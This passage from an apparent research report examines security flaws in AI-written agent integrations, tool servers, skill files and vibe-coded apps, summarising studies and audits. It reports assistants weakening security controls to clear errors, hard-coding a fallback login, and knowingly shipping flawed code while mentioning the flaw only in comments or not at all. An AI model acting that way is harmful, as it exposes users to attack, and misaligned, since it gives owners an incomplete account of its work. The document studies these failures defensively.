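| Too much privilege | A program that runs as administrator without needing to | 835 |
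| Secrets | A password or key in the code | 294 |
| Weak settings | Debug mode left on, or secrets written to a log | 163 |
| Open network access | A service that accepts connections from any address | 153 |
| Unencrypted traffic | A connection with encryption switched off | 96 |

Most of the total is therefore unpinned software. If a project fetches "version 4" of a component, whoever controls that label can change what it refers to, and the project will run the new code automatically. Naming an exact, unchangeable version prevents this. Unpinned software is a risk, but a much less urgent one than a leaked password, and human developers use such labels all the time.

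The 835 cases of excess privilege matter more for agent integrations because a program's privileges determine how much damage a flaw elsewhere can do. An obvious explanation for why assistants write such code is that a program with administrator rights won't fail for lack of permission.

Apparent secrets made up 99.6% of the smells that the models rated critical, but most were harmless. Sakib and colleagues confirmed that 272 of the 294 looked like secrets, but found that only 74 of those (27%) were genuine. The others would include placeholder passwords in examples, for instance. Treating every critical rating as a critical flaw in agents' code would therefore have been wrong about three-quarters of the time.

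People introduced 50 of the 74 genuine secrets (67.6%) and agents introduced the other 24, so a leaked secret in an agent's pull request isn't necessarily the agent's doing. A person working alongside an agent may paste in a key to get something running. The counts don't show that agents are more careful than people, because the study doesn't report how much of the relevant code each wrote.

Reviewers and automated tools reported only 14 of the 74. A chart on the poster labels the other 60 "silently removed", so someone may have noticed a few of them without commenting.

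In a check of 376 changes, about 91% of the smells the two models flagged matched human labels, and the models found 78% of the smells that people found. The true number of smells could therefore be somewhat higher.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares agents with people, which this study does not. Its scans found hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. Rates for individual agents ranged from 0.5% for Codex and Cursor to 3.3% for Claude Code, so whether agents look better or worse than people depends on the agent. The products may also be used for different kinds of work, and connecting an application to five outside services involves more keys that could leak than fixing a spelling mistake does.

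### Secrets in configuration files

An agent integration needs keys for whatever it connects to, and the simplest place to put them is the configuration file that lists the tool servers. If the developer then publishes the project, the keys are published too. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* that MCP configuration files routinely expose secrets.

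GitGuardian counted 24,008 different secrets in the files it studied, and partly blames the documentation for tool servers, which often includes instructions to put credentials directly in the configuration. An assistant that follows those instructions will write this flaw into the integration. GitGuardian confirmed that 8.8% of the secrets, about 2,100, worked when it found them, according to *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026), a summary by the password-management company Passwork. That is a minimum, because many kinds of password and private key can't be tested automatically.

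GitGuardian found about 29 million secrets on public GitHub in 2025. The MCP files account for less than 0.1% of them, but leaks of this kind barely existed a year earlier.

According to daily.dev's summary of the GitGuardian report, 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, against a baseline of 1.5%. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also reports a high figure for Claude Code, although it counts pull requests rather than commits. GitGuardian cautions that the leaks may reflect human mistakes as well as AI failures.

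The configuration file should contain only the name of a setting. The key itself should be in the environment or in a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and gives them to authorised programs. If a key has already been published, the owner has to cancel it and create a new one, because the project's history still contains the old key even after it is deleted from the file.

### When AI writes the safeguards

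A developer might also ask an AI system to write protections against these risks. One such protection is a guardrail tool, a small program that checks a user's request and the agent's planned action, and returns true if it detects a risk. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes these tools as it encounters new risks, then keeps and reuses them.

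On average, more than 20% of the tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote contained vulnerabilities, even though the prompt told the models to avoid ten named weaknesses. For one combination of model and subject, the share was 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models focused on detecting the risk and neglected the safety of the tool itself. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

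Four security researchers checked the language model's scoring by inspecting 360 of the tools without seeing its results. They found 86 vulnerable tools (24%), compared with the model's 89, and their classifications matched the model's for more than 90% of individual tools. After a separate model-driven step repaired the tools, the researchers still found flaws in 26 of another 360 (7%).

A guardrail can be free of such flaws and still make wrong decisions, either by letting a harmful action through or by blocking a harmless one. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 252 cases with and without the help of the finished tools. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

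| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with guardrail tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases missed, out of 155 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmless cases flagged, out of 97 | 91 | 53 |

The tools hardly changed how many dangerous cases got through. They reduced false alarms, but the system still flagged more than half of the harmless cases. The result may overstate the tools' benefit, because the system wrote them while working through these same cases.

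In practice, harmless actions would far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. At the rates above, the guardrail would stop all or nearly all of the ten, but it would also stop about 540 of the 990 harmless actions. Only about one alarm in 55 would be for a harmful action, so the owner would probably switch the guardrail off within a day.

An AI system can also write a permission policy, which states in advance what a tool may access. For their file-access tests, Huang and colleagues had a language model draft a list of folders for each tool from its description, its inputs and the way it starts. The system then expanded the list to cover the files the tool's code needed, and checked that a normal call still worked.

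The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate these policies were. A policy that is too strict would make legitimate access look like a violation, and one that is too permissive would hide a real violation. Their check that a normal call works can catch only policies that are too strict. Widening a policy to fit the code is also risky, because if the code already opens a file it shouldn't, the policy may allow it.

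If an assistant writes a policy that is too strict, the agent stops working, somebody complains, and the assistant loosens the policy. Nobody complains about a policy that is too permissive, because everything works. Over months, this would make policies steadily looser, even if the assistant's first drafts were too strict as often as they were too permissive.

The countermeasure is to test for refusals as well as successes. For the shop, one test would have a customer ask for their own order, and another would have the same customer ask for somebody else's. Only the second test can reveal a missing permission check, and a request to test whether the agent works doesn't specifically call for the assistant to write it.

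## Agents that write tools and instructions for other agents

In the cases so far, a person asked for the integration or at least published it. Some agents also write tools and skill files on their own initiative during another task and keep them for later. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists tool creation among the main ways an agent can improve without changes to its underlying model. The agent that later uses a tool may handle different data and have more powerful credentials than the agent that wrote it.

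### How a flaw passes from one agent to another

Suppose a supplier sends the shop's agent a compressed archive of product photos, and the agent writes a small tool to unpack it.

1. **The model writes the tool.** The tool puts each file wherever the archive specifies. That works for the supplier's photos, but an archive can specify a place outside the intended folder, so the tool has a path traversal flaw. Telling the model to avoid flaws may not prevent this, as Yang and colleagues found with guardrail tools.
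2. **The agent stores the tool** in a shared library, or the owner publishes it, with a description such as "unpacks an archive into a folder".
3. **Another agent loads it.** Months later, the shop's bookkeeping agent has to open an archive that a stranger attached to an invoice. It searches the library by description and finds a match.
4. **The flaw runs with the second agent's authority.** The bookkeeping agent can write to the accounts folder, so a hostile archive could overwrite the accounts.

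The usual fix for path traversal would prevent this, and recent versions of Python apply it to archives by default.

The code is the same in the first step and the last, but the source of the archive and the agent's permissions have changed. Someone who reviewed the tool when it only unpacked a trusted supplier's photos might reasonably have approved it. *TRUSS* (2026), a paper on generating skills automatically, notes that the effective authority of a skill file also depends on the agent that loads it.

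Programmers inherit flaws from code they reuse, but they usually read some documentation before deciding where to use a library, and a popular library has maintainers and other users who report problems. An agent can read a skill file and act on it with no person in between. The file may also contain instructions in plain English, and a scanner that looks for unsafe code would miss a careless one such as "if this fails, run it as administrator". *Skill-Inject* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks through skill files, recommends treating these files as untrusted by default and giving each skill only the permissions it needs.

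Flawed tools may also stay in use for a long time. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, describe a ratchet in which a library gains tools but hardly ever loses them. Agents keep whatever helps them finish tasks, which favors tools that don't validate their input, because validation slows a tool down and sometimes makes it refuse to run. Ren and colleagues, however, consider changes to tools easier to reverse than changes to a model. Both can be right, because a tool is easy to delete, but people have no reason to delete one that works and whose flaw is hidden. The ratchet is still mostly theoretical. Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in support, but the part in which agents reused their own tools lasted only two tasks.

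*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and flagged at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Skills that came with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as those with only instructions. An automated system flagged the skills, and about 87% of its flags were correct in a sample of 200 skills that people had labelled. The 26.1% figure covers skills in general, not specifically those written by AI.

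### The misevolution experiment

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when agents reuse their own tools. They coined the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended or harmful results, even when nobody attacks it.

The researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks, with each pair built around a different type of vulnerability. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as extracting an archive to a given folder, and the agent could create a tool for it and save the tool for later. The second task was similar but potentially sensitive. For example, the new archive might contain a file whose path leads outside the folder.

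The agent's published instructions promised a reward for creating helpful tools and a further $1,000,000 for solving the task. They told the agent to verify arguments before calling a tool, but didn't otherwise mention security.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the agent had acted unsafely in the second task. It sorted the unsafe cases into two types:

- **Unsafe tool:** the tool from the first task was itself vulnerable.
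- **Unsafe use:** the tool was sound, but the agent applied it unsafely, typically by leaving out a security check that the new task needed.

| Model | Unsafe tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
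| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 34.5% | 31% | 65.5% |

Nearly half of the unsafe cases involved a sound tool, so even a perfect scanner that checked every tool before the agent stored it would have left an unsafe rate of about 31%.

Shao and colleagues also wrote five pairs of more realistic tasks. In one, the agent shares an event poster by creating a public link, and must later share a draft financial report with the company's board. A tool that creates public links suits the poster but not the report, even though the tool has no bug. In another, an agent wrote a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which could identify a patient.

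The 65.5% average is a rough figure. Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so one case changes its rate by four percentage points. GPT-4o's 76% is 19 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56% is 14 cases, with an interval of 37% to 73%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the models reliably, and the model with the lowest rate was also the judge. The average over eight models is also less precise than an average over 200 separate cases, because all eight were tested on the same 25.

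The researchers also chose every case because a particular flaw was possible, so 65.5% isn't the share of all self-made tools that are unsafe. They report no comparison with agents that did the second task from scratch. Those agents might have made many of the same mistakes, which would mean that the problem is insecure code in general and that reuse adds little to it.

Lin and colleagues overstate the result in their June 2026 survey, writing that agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generate and reuse vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. The original table has exactly 76% for GPT-4o, and 60% and 56% for the two Gemini 2.5 models. Those totals also include cases where the agent used a sound tool unsafely. The share with a vulnerable tool was 48% for GPT-4o and 24% to 32% for the Gemini models. The introduction to the original paper also has "over 76%", so the mistake did not start with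 the survey.

### What later models did

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar test of 11 later models, again with 25 cases. The unsafe rate ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged 43%.

This suggests some progress since the 2025 figure of 65.5%, but the measure changed. The newer test counts a case only if the agent reuses the stored tool and the outcome is unsafe, so it misses cases where the agent ignores the tool and writes unsafe new code. The reported rate of zero before agents could store tools also means little, because no case could count without a stored tool. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the results don't cover the newest models.

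The researchers also tried reminding agents that stored tools and downloaded code might be unsafe. Across ten of the models, this lowered the average unsafe rate for reused tools only from 43% to 35%, and for one model the rate rose. The same reminder sometimes worked far better in a second test, where agents came across public projects containing hidden malicious code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 86% of these projects without the reminder and 3% with it, although several other models barely improved. This may be because the public projects contain malicious code that a model can find if told to look, whereas the agent's own tool contains nothing suspicious and only lacks a check.

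*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed test that followed skill files through each step. It combined four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with several methods of turning experience into skills, making 21 set-ups that all ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent did 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and kept only its skills between tasks. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session.

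In one example, a user asks an agent for a Git hook (a script that Git runs automatically) that sends a project's private settings to an outside address. The user also asks the agent to save this as a skill for the team's standard hooks. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project, and the agent follows the skill and leaks the settings.

All 21 set-ups wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 did harm there. On average, the agents did harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average fell to 1.5%.

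The experiment shows that a stored skill can cause harm in a new session after the original request is gone. Nearly all of the harm came from malicious requests rather than ordinary work, but the test looked for completed harmful goals and might not have counted an accidental flaw like the one in the archive tool.

Mao and colleagues then checked each skill both when the agent wrote it and when a later task retrieved it. In two set-ups, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents completed 41% of the final tasks instead of 53%. With a version that kept more of each skill's useful content, harm was 5.3% and the agents completed 52% of the tasks.

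### The package that didn't exist

Accidental errors can also spread through skill files. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces one case to a commit of 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-generated skill files to a public GitHub repository, apparently without human review. At least two of the files instructed agents to modernise old code by running react-codeshift, a package that did not exist.

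Two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, have similar names, and Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, concludes that a model blended them. Nobody has a record of this, and Aikido later presented part of the story as a guess, but the explanation fits the evidence well.

By the time Eriksen acted, the name was in 237 repositories, though most were forks, which are copies of a whole project that GitHub users can make with a click. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. Eriksen found no major projects among the repositories, but nobody had corrected the name in any of the copies.

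The skill files used npx, a command that downloads a package if it is missing and then runs it. It prompts for confirmation first, but an agent can confirm by itself. For 89 days, anyone could have registered the package name, and their code would have run with the permissions of every agent that followed the instructions. Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026 and published a harmless placeholder.

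The placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads mostly to automated copying and security scans. Downloads of a package that nobody uses normally drop to zero, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skill files. That seems likely, but download counts don't show who is downloading, and a few of the downloads could have come from curious people.

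Before putting a package's name in a skill file, a developer should check that the package exists, check who published it, and name an exact version. Checking only that the package exists would have caught the error in October, but it would not be enough once an attacker had registered the name.

### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured this problem in 16 models. They found that 19.7% of recommended packages didn't exist and collected 205,474 different invented names, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

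In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the package names they produced against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented names. Earlier versions of the paper reported 4.6% to 6.1%, mainly because they counted some correct names as invented.

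Most of the drop from 19.7% comes from better open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had a rate of 4.8%, while the best commercial model of 2024 was already at 3.6%. Small open models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 39% of the packages from one very small DeepSeek model didn't exist. An agent using such a model would need much closer checking.

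Churilov tested models that answered without looking anything up. A coding assistant that can search the registry would probably invent fewer names, but Churilov didn't measure this.

An invented package name is dangerous only if somebody registers it. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (about 1%) had been registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

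### Ten tools from the same model

Invented names also give some idea of how often models repeat a mistake, which affects the risk from a whole library of tools. Suppose 20% of agent-generated tools are flawed, and a library contains ten tools.

Each tool has an 80% chance of being sound. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten tools are sound is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the library has an 89% chance of containing at least one flawed tool. The flaws could instead be fully correlated, for instance because all ten tools copy one pattern that is either safe or unsafe. The chance of at least one flawed tool is then only 20%, but if one tool is flawed, all ten are.

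Real libraries are probably somewhere in between. If the ten tools form five pairs, and both tools in a pair always have the same outcome, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| How the flaws are related | Chance of at least one flawed tool | Average number of flawed tools | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89% | 2 | 2.2 |
| Five pairs with the same fate | 67% | 2 | 3 |
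| All ten with the same fate | 20% | 2 | 10 |

When the agents that write a library's tools share training, their mistakes are less likely to be independent, because a model that has learned an unsafe pattern tends to repeat it. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that when Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, 43% of the invented names came back in all ten attempts. Random errors would almost never repeat this consistently.

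Different models also share mistakes, but fewer. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, about 5% of the total. For a typical pair of models, about 22% of the names that either one invented came from both. Churilov suggests that tutorials with the wrong package names may have ended up in every company's training data.

Package names may not be a good guide to flaws in code. In IOActive's tests, the same model given the same prompt sometimes wrote secure code in one run and vulnerable code in another. Ten tools for ten different jobs also share fewer patterns than ten tools that all open files. So the flaws in the shop's library could be fairly close to independent of one another, even if one model wrote all of it.

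If the flaws are independent, somebody has to check every tool, because nine sound tools are no evidence that the tenth is sound. If either all the tools have the flaw or none do, checking one is enough, and correcting a single template could fix them all. But a second model with similar training might miss the same flaw when it reviews the code.

Shared mistakes also matter beyond a single library. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent that writes ten tools, and each tool has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the flaws were independent, about 890 shops would have at least one flawed tool, but the flaws would differ, and an attacker would have to find them one by one. If every shop used the same assistant, and either all the tools had the same flaw or none did, there would be an 80% chance that no shop was vulnerable and a 20% chance that all of them were vulnerable to the same attack. The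 average number of flawed tools is 2,000 in both cases. Each shop is more likely to be safe in the second case, but that case is worse for anyone concerned about many businesses failing at once.

### Whether flawed code feeds back into training

Insecure AI-written code, once published, could also enter the training data of later models and make them write more insecure code. There is good evidence that AI-written code is common in public repositories, including those of tool servers, and that companies train models on public code. But nobody appears to have measured whether this raises the rate of flaws in later models' code.

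It wouldn't have to. Suppose people write flawed code 20% of the time, half of the training data is AI-written, and a model's flaw rate is always *k* times the rate in its training data. A first model, trained only on human code, has a rate of *k* × 20%. Each later model has:

new rate = *k* × (half of 20% + half of the previous model's rate)

If *k* is 1, the rate stays at 20%, however much AI-written code there is. If *k* is 1.2, the first model has a rate of 24%, and the rates of later models rise towards 30%. If *k* is 0.8, the rate starts at 16% and falls towards 13%, so AI-written code would make the training data safer.

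The feedback is harmful only if models write worse code than they learn from. This is hard to judge because most security tests have no human baseline. Companies can also lower *k* by filtering training data or rewarding secure code.

The closest experimental evidence comes from another part of the study by Shao and colleagues, which compared models before and after training on tasks the models had generated themselves. The models became less safe, gradually in one run of 200 training steps, even though the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. But the tests mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests, such as writing malware. A model could become less likely to refuse and still write parameterised queries as reliably as before. Most of the models were also small, and they trained on their own output in a closed loop, which is quite different from a company mixing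 some AI-written code into a huge training set.

The claim that flawed code makes later models worse is, for now, a conjecture, and newer models don't show the decline it predicts either. Veracode's average pass rate has stayed level or risen slightly since 2025, and leading models invent packages about as often as the best commercial models did in 2024. Better training could still be cancelling out a harmful effect.

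The react-codeshift case shows only that copies of an error can spread from one repository to another, though it is sometimes presented as a preview of this loop. Researchers could use it to test for the loop by checking whether models trained on data from after October 2025 suggest the name more often than older models do, since it seems to have been absent from public code before then. But public articles now warn about react-codeshift, and training on them could make models either more or less likely to suggest the name. An invented name that has spread through skill files without anyone writing about it would provide a clearer test.

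## Why assistants leave security out, and what instructions change

Most of the flaws described so far don't stop the software from working, so neither the assistant's tests nor the user is likely to catch them. The most detailed evidence of how these flaws arise comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). The study audited live applications, worked out how each flaw had been introduced, and then gave an assistant some of the same tasks again with different instructions.

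### An audit of 200 live applications

Vibe-coded applications aren't labeled as such, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and of Lovable, a platform that builds applications from plain-language requests. They found 74,800 repositories and dropped those that were very small, very large or not really applications. They kept 9,041 of the remaining 38,078, those in which AI had written the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the code.

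The median application had about 8,250 lines of code and went from first commit to last in just over eight days. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. The researchers picked 200 of the 984 at random.

Two coding assistants, each with two sets of security instructions, audited every application and produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that a person had introduced left 2,125. An AI system then traced whether an outsider's input could reach each flaw and tried a harmless probe on the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these separately and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

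The reviewers rejected only 8% of the cases that reached them. In Trend Micro's search of tool servers, reviewers rejected nearly 80%, probably in part because no one had first tried those flaws on a running system. Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the applications for missed flaws, without seeing the results, and found no new ones. With such a small sample, though, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

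Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the average was about six. The researchers rated 66% of the flaws critical or high in severity. The most common kind was broken access control, which mostly means missing or incomplete permission checks. It affected 64% of the applications, ahead of injection (54%) and faulty logins (51.5%).

Applications with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4 flaws, while those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1. Per thousand lines, however, the smaller applications had more flaws (0.85 against 0.22). The audit didn't include human-written applications for comparison, so it can't show whether vibe-coded applications are less secure than others.

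### Eight ways to lose a security rule

Two of the researchers then read the code, commit history and comments around each flaw and described how it came about. Their descriptions fell into eight groups, which they call failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The assistant breaks a rule that nobody stated, such as hashing (scrambling) passwords before storing them | 55.5% |
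| Demo-oriented design | The assistant builds in a shortcut that is only good enough for a demonstration | 14.7% |
| Incomplete change propagation | The assistant protects one part of the code but not the others that need it | 9.3% |
| Function-fix side effects | The assistant clears an error by weakening a security control | 8.4% |
| User-dependent security | The application relies on a step that the user doesn't know about, such as keeping backups out of a public repository | 6.1% |
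| Forgotten obligations | The assistant puts off a security task and never returns to it | 4.2% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something invented, such as an encryption function that doesn't exist | 1.1% |
| Insecure instructions | The request itself calls for something unsafe | 0.8% |

More than half of the flaws broke a rule that nobody had stated. People describe what they want to see, and an app looks the same on the screen whether or not it hashes passwords, so they rarely ask for such rules. Checking that an order belongs to the person asking about it is another example.

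The 55.5% is partly an inference. The researchers worked from repositories, not from users' conversations with the assistant, so they usually couldn't tell whether a user had asked for a protection that the assistant left out. For the same reason, the 0.8% for insecure instructions is a minimum, because it includes only cases where the instruction survived in the project. In one case, the assistant followed an instruction in a project's instruction file to put an OpenAI key in the code and disguise it by shifting each letter.

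Forgotten obligations are rare, but 90% were rated critical or high severity. One live application had a login page that accepted any password. Its code contained a comment to add password verification once the database had a password field and, "for now, just log them in." Function fixes can be as severe. When one application's login service returned an error, the assistant worked around it by adding a second login method with a fixed username and password written into the code.

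In the clearest example of incomplete change propagation, the assistant wrote a check that rejected any request without a valid key and applied it to a new group of routes, the addresses at which a web application accepts requests. It didn't add the check to eleven older routes, for jobs such as transcribing audio, so anyone could still use them without a key.

The same slip is easy to imagine in a tool server. As an illustration, suppose the shop's server already has eleven tools that take an order number. The owner asks for a refund tool that works only on the customer's own orders, and the assistant writes this:

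```python
@tool
@own_orders_only                     # the new check
def refund(order_id, amount): ...

@tool                                # one of eleven older tools
def change_address(order_id, address): ...
```

The owner tries to refund somebody else's order, sees the server refuse, and concludes that the server now protects orders. But a customer can still redirect somebody else's parcel, because the redirect tool doesn't check who owns the order. The fix is to put the ownership check in the one place that every tool call passes through, so that a tool skips it only if somebody deliberately exempts it.

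### Replaying 70 flaws

To find out what would have prevented these flaws, Deng and colleagues selected 70 of them, covering every failure mode except hallucination. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw and asked an assistant for the same feature again. They checked by hand whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had come back. The reintroduction rate is the share of runs in which such a flaw came back.

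The baseline condition gave a short, non-expert prompt to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of the three OpenAI models tested. The seven other conditions each changed one thing. Every condition had three runs per flaw, or 210 runs, for a total of 1,680.

| Condition | Flaws reintroduced, out of 210 runs | Reintroduction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for code that is "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Adding a skill file on security | 25 | 11.9% |
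| Asking for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Asking the assistant to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production cut the rate by more than half, even though those words contain no security advice. They couldn't have helped if the assistant had simply not known the rules, so for many of these flaws it must have known them but not applied them when given only the short prompt. Deng and colleagues classify hidden security rules as a "knowledge defect", meaning that the assistant or the user failed to recognise what the application needed. The assistant's part, at least, seems better described as a failure to apply what it knew.

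One explanation is that a short request doesn't specify what kind of program the user wants. A quick demonstration doesn't need hashed passwords, and an assistant that added every possible protection to a throwaway script would be slow and annoying. A user who asks for code that is "ready for production" removes that ambiguity.

The stronger model did no better than the baseline, which fits Veracode's finding that the average security of models' code has changed little. The weaker model was clearly worse, so capability matters up to a point.

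The detailed prompt had the worst result, although it asked for the same features. The researchers concluded from the records of the runs that the assistant followed the technical instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. A user who specifies how to build something may unknowingly specify an unsafe method.

That seems to conflict with *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which used four versions of the prompt for each of 165 small Python tasks, ranging from an expert's precise description to a novice's vague one. Clearer and more complete prompts produced safer code. But the prompts deliberately described only what the function should do, with no instructions about method. Both results make sense if being precise about the goal makes code safer, while being precise about the method can make it less safe. Nobody has tested that directly,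 and the two studies also differ in the size of the tasks and the age of the models.

Results also varied by failure mode. The table leaves out two modes with only 12 runs per condition.

| Failure mode | Baseline | "Ready for production" | Security skill | Self-review | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 24% | 6% | 9% | 24% | 36% |
| Demo-oriented design | 31% | 12% | 12% | 26% | 55% |
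| Function-fix side effects | 48% | 26% | 26% | 41% | 56% |
| Incomplete change propagation | 13% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Forgotten obligations | 29% | 14% | 29% | 29% | 52% |

The hardest behavior to suppress was fixing an error by weakening a security control. Even under the best conditions, assistants did this in about a quarter of the runs. This matters for agent integrations because the quickest way to clear a permission error is to grant more permission.

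The experiment has several limits. The tasks came from web applications, not agents. The researchers chose the flaws because an assistant had already introduced them once, so 25.7% is not the rate for ordinary tasks. Some flaws would probably have disappeared on a second attempt whatever the instructions. A run counted as safe if the original flaw did not reappear, even if the assistant introduced a different one.

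Each condition also had only three runs per flaw, and in 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, the three identical runs didn't all give the same result. Runs for the same flaw still tend to have similar results, so 210 runs provide less information than 210 separate tasks would. The 95% interval around the baseline would be 20–32% if all the runs were independent and 15–36% if the three runs for each flaw always gave the same result; the actual interval is somewhere between the two. The differences of two or three points for self-review and well-structured code could therefore easily be due to chance. The large differences are much harder to explain by chance, since every condition used the same 70 flaws.

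The experiment tested asking for production-ready code and adding a security skill separately, so it doesn't show whether they would work better together. Neither was enough alone. Over ten independent tasks like these, the chance of at least one flaw would be 95% at the baseline rate and still 69% at a rate of 11%.

### Recognising a flaw and shipping it anyway

Deng and colleagues also read the records of the 434 runs that reintroduced a flaw. In 90 of them (20.7%), the assistant explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. Users who don't read code will miss a warning that appears only in a code comment.

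The 20.7% leaves out runs in which the assistant noticed a risk and fixed it, because the researchers reviewed only the failures. It therefore doesn't measure how often assistants ignore a risk they have noticed. Perhaps they fix most of the risks they notice.

A second study found a wider gap by asking the assistants about their code afterwards. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects where there had once been a known memory flaw, and had assistants write the missing part. When an assistant's version contained the old flaw, the researchers asked it whether the code it had just written had any bugs. The assistants identified that specific flaw in 69.9% of cases, but had rarely mentioned it when they delivered the code. GPT-6 Astra identified it in 75.8% of cases when asked and never mentioned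 it unprompted.

The researchers asked this question only about flawed code. An assistant that always lists several possible bugs would score well on flawed code but also raise many false alarms on sound code, which the study doesn't measure. Still, naming the exact flaw takes more than guesswork, and this suggests that a separate review after the code is written could catch many flaws.

Two differences between the studies may explain why a request for self-review achieved so little in the replay experiment. In that experiment, the request was part of the original prompt, so the review was one more item in a job that the assistant was trying to finish. In the other study, the question came afterwards and asked only about bugs. The flaws also differed. A memory error is visible in the code itself, while a missing permission check is visible only to someone who knows that the rule should exist.

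*SecureVibe* (2026) found that, among working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the secure ones more often included planning, code and tests aimed at the specific risk in the task. This correlation doesn't show that these steps made the solutions secure, because a risk that is easy to spot makes both the planning and a secure result more likely.

### When the existing code is the instruction

Sun and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether assistants also write insecure code because they imitate the project they are working in. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions with the same request. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one version and contained the same kind of flaw in the other.

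All five models tested produced secure solutions less often in the insecure projects, by 35.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. When the researchers asked the assistants to explain flawed code, the assistants said in 76.5% of their explanations that the code followed another, similarly flawed part of the project.

The effect was much smaller in a second set of 96 tasks, where the assistant wrote a new web application beside finished ones that it didn't need to use. The share of new applications that were both working and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure. Imitation seems to matter most when the assistant has to read the existing code to complete its task.

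When an assistant adds a tool to an existing tool server, the existing tools serve as examples. If the shop's eleven tools look up orders without checking who owns the order, the assistant may write the twelfth the same way. Fixing the old tools first would remove those eleven flaws and make the assistant less likely to repeat them in the new tool.

Instructions changed how much the assistants imitated a project's existing code. Telling them to follow the project's style made them copy more, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the gap in secure code between safe and unsafe projects widened from 49 to 55 percentage points. Telling them not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the gap for every model. A general reminder to follow security best practices narrowed it too, but GPT-5.6 Sol still wrote secure code less often in unsafe projects (68% of cases) than in safe ones (100%).

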